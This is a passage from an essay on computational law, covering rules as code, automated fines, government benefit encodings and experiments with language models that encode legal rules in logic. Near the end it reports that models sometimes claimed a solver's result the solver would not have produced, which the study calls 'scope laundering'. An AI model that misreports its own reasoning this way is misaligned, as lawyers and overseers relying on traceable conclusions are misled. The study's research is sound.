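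McBride and Diver (2024), in *Research Study on Computational Law*, pursue that concern for COHUBICOL, the research project to which Hildebrandt also belongs. McBride, drawing on Hildebrandt's earlier work, traces the right to contest the law to the technology of writing. A written rule reaches people far from its author, and they have to interpret it. They disagree, and someone must settle the dispute. McBride argues that replacing text with code as the medium of law could put this whole process of interpretation, disagreement and settlement at risk.

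In the study's chapter on rules as code, Diver distinguishes legality from legalism. Under legalism, laws are commands for citizens to follow, whereas under legality citizens have some part, however distant, in making the rules and can dispute what a rule ought to mean in their own circumstances. Diver thinks that code pushes law towards legalism because it runs immediately, leaving no time for anyone to interpret it.

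Diver and his colleagues use the phrase "effect on legal effect" for two kinds of influence. A legal search engine may change which precedents a lawyer finds, and so how a case turns out, but the result is still an ordinary judgment that a higher court can overturn. Code with the force of law would change what a legal effect is, because a person's rights would depend on a program's execution rather than on a decision that someone must justify. Diver welcomes some uses of rules as code, such as software that labels the parts of a statute or catches contradictions in a draft, because the product is still a text that people can argue about, but he believes that code should never have legal effect.

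Software can fix the meaning of a rule in practice even when it has no authority to do so. Diver's example is Universal Credit, a British welfare benefit designed to be digital. A report by the Child Poverty Action Group found that the reading of the law built into the system differed from the legislation. The system also left officials little room for workarounds, such as accepting a claim earlier than usual when fairness called for it. The legislation still bound the government, but the designers had settled on their reading before any claimant could contest it. The group did not think digital systems inevitably cause such problems, and said careful design could have avoided some of them.

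Programmers may not realise that they are interpreting the law. *Rules, Computation and Politics*, a study of French housing benefit, identifies three kinds of unnoticed choice that developers make when they translate the law into code: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". The researchers had no access to Cristal, the official source code, so they wrote their own version of the calculation and met the civil servants who write the housing rules, steps that few claimants could take.

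A court challenge may not undo such choices either. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes American federal agencies that require officials to evaluate claims in digital systems. The design of those systems influences what goes into the administrative record, which judges rely on when they review a decision.

### When the text and the code disagree

The best reply from defenders of rules as code is that the legal text is binding and the code is only a reading of it. Diver quotes Matthew Waddington, a legislative drafter, who says that rules as code is "not really about automating legal decisions". Waddington distinguishes what an Act says, which an encoding can help to show, from what it means for a person's rights. He wants the logic to stay traceable to the text and open to correction or appeal. Barraclough, Fraser and Barnes, whom Diver also cites,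 would call an encoding an interpretation of the law, not a translation. On this view, an official encoding has about the same standing as a government leaflet, which is useful and usually right, but a court would follow the statute if the two differed.

Making the code binding would be much harder to defend. Diver discusses a scenario in which drafters write the law in code and generate a readable version for the public, so that officials and citizens work from different versions of the law. If a judge then had to fill a gap, she would write her ruling in prose, and a programmer, probably a government employee, would have to interpret it in order to turn it into code.

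The defenders have a good answer to the question of authority but a weaker one to a practical problem. People tend to believe what an official program tells them, and someone wrongly refused a benefit may never check the statute. But a clerk can also misread a statute, and may leave no record of how. If a government published its encoding, with the section of the Act beside each rule, critics could find a bad reading and challenge it for everyone at once. The French researchers would not have had to rebuild the housing calculation if they had been able to read the original.

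### From advice to fines

More is at stake when software punishes people as well as advising them. In Stanford Law School's *The Cop in the Backseat* (2021), Genesereth starts with a friendly officer in the car and gradually arrives at one who can "ding us" for violations. The car already has an internet connection, so it could report speeding to the motor vehicle department immediately. Insurers already track how some customers drive and adjust their premiums. The dashboard could therefore show a driver's fines and insurance bill rising next to her speed, and Genesereth wonders whether seeing this would make her slow down.

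Genesereth expects such a system to improve safety and efficiency, but he asks whether automatic reporting would violate privacy and whether it is equitable to treat people differently because of personal characteristics. When audiences tell him it will never happen, he replies that the question is whether it should. Moving from warning about speeding to reporting it is a small technical step, because a car needs much the same data for both, but reporting has far greater consequences for the driver. She can ignore a mistaken warning, but she has to pay or contest a mistaken fine, and reporting gives the state a record of how she drives.

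Genesereth also gives the best argument for leniency, elsewhere in the same talk. He imagines a woman slightly exceeding the speed limit to get her brother to a train, and a husband driving his pregnant wife to hospital. People might be willing to let such things go, he says, but legislators cannot write every exception into the law, because there are too many and some cannot be foreseen. A programmer cannot write them all into the car either, but a police officer who stops the husband can see his pregnant wife in the passenger seat.

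Diver makes the same case for public services, drawing on Michael Lipsky's work on "street-level bureaucracy". Lipsky argued that police officers, benefits staff and others who deal directly with the public must stay open to the possibility that a case is special. But discretion also lets officials favour some people over others, and Genesereth is right that people resent paying a fine when others go free. Rigid software may not get rid of discretion, though, because Diver suggests that officials may work around the software where nobody can see.

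A government could have a person review each automatic report before anyone owed money. The husband would then avoid the fine if he knew to explain himself and the reviewer had time to listen. But review would also reduce the savings that made automation attractive, and Hildebrandt expects contestability to be sacrificed when it conflicts with efficiency. These objections are strong against automatic fines but barely apply to a car that tells its driver the speed limit.

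### Would the law become more complex?

Legislators have some reason to keep rules simple, because a rule that nobody understands is hard to obey. Software that made complicated rules bearable would weaken that reason. Genesereth, who sees "virtue in complexity", would welcome more detailed rules. In 2015 he also suggested that regulators might write more categorical rules as the technology spread, which would allow it to be used more widely.

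Automation can also push lawmakers towards simplicity. Diver cites a Danish policy of basing legislation on simple rules and unambiguous terms where possible, so that agencies can process more cases automatically. He worries that governments will then neglect policies that depend on judgment because they don't fit the software. A program can apply a hundred exact conditions more easily than the single word "reasonable", so the most likely result may be law with fewer vague words and more conditions. Encoding would add further complexity, because someone has to update the code whenever the text changes, and translating one statute may mean translating others that it relies on.

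Neither Genesereth nor Diver offers evidence that legislators have written more complicated laws because software can apply them, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. Genesereth mentions that some legal scholars think citizens have not had adequate notice of a law if it is too obscure for them to understand, and that the state cannot fairly charge them with breaking it. If people could understand a law only with the help of a program, fair notice would depend on whether they had the program and whether it encoded the law correctly.

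## What working systems and experiments show

Researchers can run cases through a program to test whether it encodes the law correctly, but this doesn't show whether the program helps anyone. CodeX's accounts of its own systems mostly describe what the code does.

### Systems built

Project CALC, Surden's attempt to put building rules into architects' design software, was left unfinished but produced some research. According to Genesereth, the team examined how much of existing building law a computer could model and how the model would work with drawing software. It also proposed principles for choosing and drafting laws suited to computer modeling.

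Symbium's Portico, which deals with much the same problem, was still a prototype in 2021, when Genesereth demonstrated its explanations for rejecting a plan. Those explanations are good evidence that the encoding runs. A homeowner would care how often the city sends plans back and how many weeks a permit takes, but his talk gave no figures for either, with or without the software.

CodeX put far more of its resources into insurance. In 2022 it launched the CodeX Insurance Initiative with the French insurer AXA, whose emerging-technology chief, Roland Scharrer, wanted computable contracts to become "the de-facto standard" for insurance worldwide. Stanford Law School's *Stanford’s CodeX Launches Insurance Initiative* promised cheaper and more transparent policies for consumers and easier regulatory compliance for insurers. Three years later Vogl told Seyfarth that the project was wrapping up,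 had made important research advances and might lead to a spin-off. He didn't mention any effect on the price or clarity of insurance. The initiative's publications listed by Stanford Law School include papers on reinsurance, gaps and overlaps in corporate insurance portfolios, and the system American insurers use to file their rates with regulators.

It also left a working program, the Insurance Analyst, which is an expert encoding in Epilog of the Aetna health plan that Stanford offers its students. The code and a set of test claims are public. Kant, Nabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning*, describe the program as deployed. There seems to be a need for it, since 82% of participants in a Stanford survey in June 2024 found checking their insurance policy frustrating. The test claims can show that the code reaches the right decision, but not that students claim for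 treatment they would otherwise have paid for themselves. Stanford could find that out by offering the tool to some students before others and comparing their claims.

Governments have run encoded rules on a much larger scale, sometimes with bad results. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) describe several cases in *Code-ifying the Law*. Colorado's benefits system asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that appears in no law or official guidance. Australia's Robodebt scheme charged welfare recipients with debts they didn't owe. Neither was rules as code in the strict sense, which means publishing an official encoding beside the legal text. These cases show that a wrong encoding can take away people's rights on a large scale, but they don't give a failure rate, because few people investigate a benefits system that works.

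One source of such errors may be the way agencies divide the work. *Catala* (2021), which introduced a French programming language for statutes, draws on interviews with lawyers and programmers in a large French administration. The agency's lawyers write a long prose specification meant to settle every question of interpretation. Programmers then write code from the specification, often without looking at the statute. The language puts each passage of the law next to its code, so that a lawyer and a programmer can work through both together. Its designers don't expect lawyers to write the code.

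### Several people, one rule

A speed limit seems like one of the easiest rules to encode. In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment in which 52 programmers, working separately, each wrote a program to issue speeding tickets. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) reported that the programmers were computer science students at West Point and had two weeks. They all received the same speeds, recorded by the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the same hand-made table of speed limits along the route.

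One group of programmers had to implement "the letter of the law". Others received a detailed written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and the researchers also explained it aloud.

Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability* describes programs written to issue speeding tickets. For the same hour-long drive, some issued none and others issued one for every reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether a minute of speeding, recorded every second, was one offence or sixty, and whether to allow a few miles an hour of tolerance, as most officers do. The law leaves these questions open because lawmakers imagined a police officer catching a driver once. The drive gave a reason for tolerance, because hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it.

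The groups worked from different instructions, so the full range overstates how much programmers would disagree if given the same ones. It still undermines the idea that a numerical rule can be coded without interpretation. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) adds that the programmers were asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in an exception for herself.

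*ICAIL 2021*, a report on that year's main conference on AI and law, describes a later study in which three people encoded the same piece of legislation over two weeks. After some cleaning of the data, the similarity of their rules rose from 16% in the first week to 38% in the second. The researchers warned that they had only three participants, a non-standard measure of similarity and no definitive account of what the legislature meant. Similarity is also a poor measure of accuracy, because two encoders can divide a statute into different rules that give the same answer in every case, or write similar rules that are wrong.

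Escher and colleagues measured accuracy, and their results are the most troubling for computational law. In 2021 they gave fifteen teams an excerpt from the American bankruptcy code and up to five hours to build a tool that would tell people whether the excerpt applied to them. The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud, child support and alimony, and certain educational debts unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student.

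The courts agree that each debt must be considered separately. Only two of the fifteen tools did this correctly and completely, one from each type of team. Some tools showed no further questions once a user reported owing child support, so a user who also had student loans never learned that she might get relief from them. Several teams thought a fraudster could escape his debts by taking out a student loan. One participant said this "doesn't seem right", but his team read the statute that way anyway.

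These mistakes concerned the clear part of the statute, so Genesereth's usual answer to vague law, which is to choose rules with little vagueness, would not have been enough to prevent them. For the vague part, six of the nine computer science teams simply asked users whether they faced undue hardship. Two took a definition from disability law, and one left hardship out, so its tool treated every student loan as permanent. The law students knew that courts had developed tests for hardship, but five of their six teams turned those tests into stricter rules than judges apply, because strict rules were easier to program.

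Adding a law student didn't reduce the error rate much, if at all. The students generally understood the statute, but their outlines and flowcharts often didn't specify what should happen to someone with several debts. In half of the mixed teams, the student took no part in testing. The mixed team that succeeded worked more as Catala's designers recommend. Its law student kept returning to the statute, got the programmer to explain the code and eventually wrote the instructions as if-then statements.

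Escher and colleagues caution against applying their findings to companies such as Intuit, which have had years to refine their products. The participants were students in a hurry who wrote ordinary web code. A logic program might have prevented one of their errors, because a rule about "any debt *D*" applies to every debt a person has, whereas a questionnaire can stop after the first. It would not have helped the teams that misread the statute. None of the participants recognised the errors in their tools.

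### Letting a model do the reading

In 2021 Genesereth thought it impractical to have software read and encode the law, even if people are slow and unreliable at it. He said language processing was fine for setting a kitchen timer but "not very reliable" with anything complex. His example was a Google translation of *The Barber of Seville* with the line "Dunkin Donuts indeed". He also thought language itself was ambiguous, a deeper problem that better software would not remove.

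His complaint about reliability is badly out of date. Language models now draft logic programs from insurance policies and pick out the legally relevant facts in a story. The ambiguity remains, though a model may hide it by giving only one reading.

Most researchers who combine models with logic use each for what it does well. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes neuro-symbolic systems as using the model to handle the variety of ordinary language and the symbolic part to carry out deterministic, traceable reasoning. The model may write the rules, supply the facts, or do both, and an interpreter then derives the answer.

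*CPUNeSy* (2026) contains a short example in which the model supplies only facts. Someone signs a subscription form, agreeing to conclude a full service contract within thirty days, and then refuses without cause. The model reads the story twice and lists the facts each time: there is a subscription form, it provides for a future contract, its parties and subject are identifiable, and one party refuses to go ahead. Because the lists match, the system applies fixed rules from Chinese law, under which the form is a preliminary contract and the refusal breaches it. If the lists had differed, the system would have given no answer.

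Two models can agree on a fact and both be wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model reads a criminal case as a prosecutor and another reads it as a defence lawyer. A solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then checks their facts against encoded Chinese statutes. In the published example, a man hands over 10 grams of the drug MDMA, but both models record 6 grams. The error doesn't affect the sentence, because the next sentencing band starts at 20 grams. With a larger quantity, it could have changed the sentence, and the solver could not have detected it because it uses only the facts the models supply.

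It therefore makes sense to grade the facts as well as the verdict. *Machina Pauliana* (2026) does so for a Dutch rule that allows transactions to be undone if they harmed a bankrupt's creditors. Three models read ten judgments and filled in dates and true-or-false criteria, from which a Catala program computed the outcome. Showing the models up to ten earlier decisions hardly changed their scores but visibly changed the reasons they gave. So although anyone can check the steps of the Catala program, a model's stated reasons for calling a criterion "true" may have little to do with its answer.

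### The insurance experiments

Researchers linked to CodeX tested the more ambitious arrangement, in which a model also writes the rules. In *Equitable Access to Justice*, Kant, Kant and colleagues (2024) gave two OpenAI models a simplified insurance policy that pays cash for hospital stays. Each model had to translate the policy into Prolog and then turn nine yes-or-no questions about coverage into queries. Over ten trials, GPT-4o averaged 2.4 correct answers out of nine, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, averaged 7.5. GPT-4o scored zero in four trials because its code contained syntax errors.

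One clause requires the customer to have a medical check-up within six months and send proof of it within seven. The policy stays in force without that proof until the seven months are up. The GPT-4o encoding that the researchers analysed left out the seven-month limit, while o1-preview handled both deadlines correctly.

In 2025, Kant, Nabi and colleagues tested seven models on the same policy and nine questions, this time also asking for direct answers without Prolog. Five models got 78% right in every trial, missing the same two questions each time. One concerned a self-inflicted injury, which the policy doesn't cover because it is not an accident. The other concerned an off-duty police officer whose son had bitten his ankle, which the policy does cover, although it excludes injuries from police service. The best model, o1-preview, scored 88%.

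Six of the seven models did worse when they wrote Prolog without help, scoring between 41% and 73%. The seventh, o1-preview, held steady at 89%. These scores may be too high, because when the code failed to run, as it often did, the researchers read it and worked out by hand what it implied. GPT-4o scored 60% under this procedure, compared with 27% in 2024, when the researchers ran its code as written.

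The researchers then gave four models expert guidance, as documentation listing the facts that every claim would contain. Three of the four answered all nine questions correctly every time. But the models no longer had to translate the test claims into Prolog, a step that had caused many of the earlier failures, so the rise to 100% doesn't measure the benefit of guidance alone.

A harder test used two fertility benefits from the Stanford student plan, with the Insurance Analyst's own test claims. OpenAI's o1 scored 95% on one benefit and 87% on the other, while the other three models scored between 37% and 72%. The o1 scores were impressive for early 2025, but they don't establish that logic helped, because Kant and colleagues didn't also ask o1 to decide the same claims directly.

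### Whether logic still adds accuracy

Two studies from 2026 did compare the approaches on newer models, and they point in different directions.

Sójka and Kowalczyk (2026), in *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale*, tested a system made by their own company, Delos AI. A language model translates each contract once into a graph of precise rules, which a person reviews. After that, a small, cheap model only chooses the relevant clause and passes on the facts, and a conventional engine computes the answer. On 400 synthetic events under four real commercial contracts, the system was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 82.8% for the best plain model, GPT-5.2 with extra reasoning.

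Most of that gap came from a single transport contract with 76 branches and price bands, on which the Delos system scored 98% and GPT-5.2 scored 46%. On the other three contracts, Delos averaged 100% and GPT-5.2 averaged 95%. The plain models almost never made arithmetic mistakes. Their errors typically came from using the wrong input in the right calculation, such as the rate for a different weight class. This result makes sense because an interpreter is good at keeping track of which rule applies.

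The result less clearly favours logic programming in particular. The plain models had to reread the whole contract for each event and do all the reasoning themselves. A fairer comparison would have been with a model that wrote an ordinary program once and then ran it. Hand-written code produced the study's reference answers, so ordinary code could evidently do the task.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which has one co-author at CodeX, tested models on a different task. Given a clause from a real non-disclosure agreement, a model had to decide whether a statement followed from the clause, contradicted it or did neither. In one condition, the models answered directly. In a second, they translated both texts into logic for a solver. In a third, they made the translation and then gave what they presented as the solver's result.

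| Model | Asked directly | Translation run through the solver | Model's own answer from the translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 74.5% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 60.3% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 48.3% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 42.1% | 58.6% |

Using the solver gave better results than direct answers for Claude and worse results for the other four models. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 48%, about the same as the solver scored with three of the models. The grading should have favoured the solver, because the researchers had relabelled the examples according to strict logic. The solver did poorly because the translations often left out an assumption that the conclusion needed, and without it nothing followed.

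Claude scored best when it gave its own answer, but the right-hand column shows that all five models sometimes reported results that the solver would not have produced. Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering". A lawyer who wants a traceable conclusion therefore needs the solver's record, because a model's statement that it reasoned formally is not evidence that it did.

The study also bears on Genesereth's point about ambiguity. One clause allowed a company to use confidential information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. Strictly, this forbids use for purposes not stated in the agreement only if the agreement states the purpose of disclosure, but most readers would probably take it to forbid such use. Even the study's trained annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples.

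The two results are compatible because the systems translate text into logic at different times. At Delos, a person checks one translation, which is then used for thousands of invoices. In the non-disclosure test, every example needed a new translation that nobody corrected, and only the model that translated best gained from the logic. So in 2026, logic still improved accuracy for long, branching rules that someone had carefully encoded in advance. For a single question about a short text, it was more likely to lower accuracy unless the model was very good at translating. Newer models have already replaced most of those in both studies, and they may both narrow the gap on branching contracts and write better encodings.

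The gains in consistency and cost depend less on which model performs best. The Delos engine always gives the same result for the same clause and facts, and it records every step. Over the 400 events, the system processed about a tenth as much text as GPT-5.2. According to Sójka and Kowalczyk, it has run for more than a year on over 150 commercial agreements, handling about 1,000 billing events a month that staff used to process by hand. This is good evidence of real use, but the users are companies paying invoices, not tenants or benefit claimants, and the system cannot yet handle standards such as "reasonable care".

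If the Delos translation of a clause is wrong, every later invoice under that clause will be wrong in the same way until someone corrects it, whereas a plain model that misreads a clause may read it correctly the next time. Sójka and Kowalczyk therefore still recommend that a person check the encoding of any high-value contract before it goes into use.
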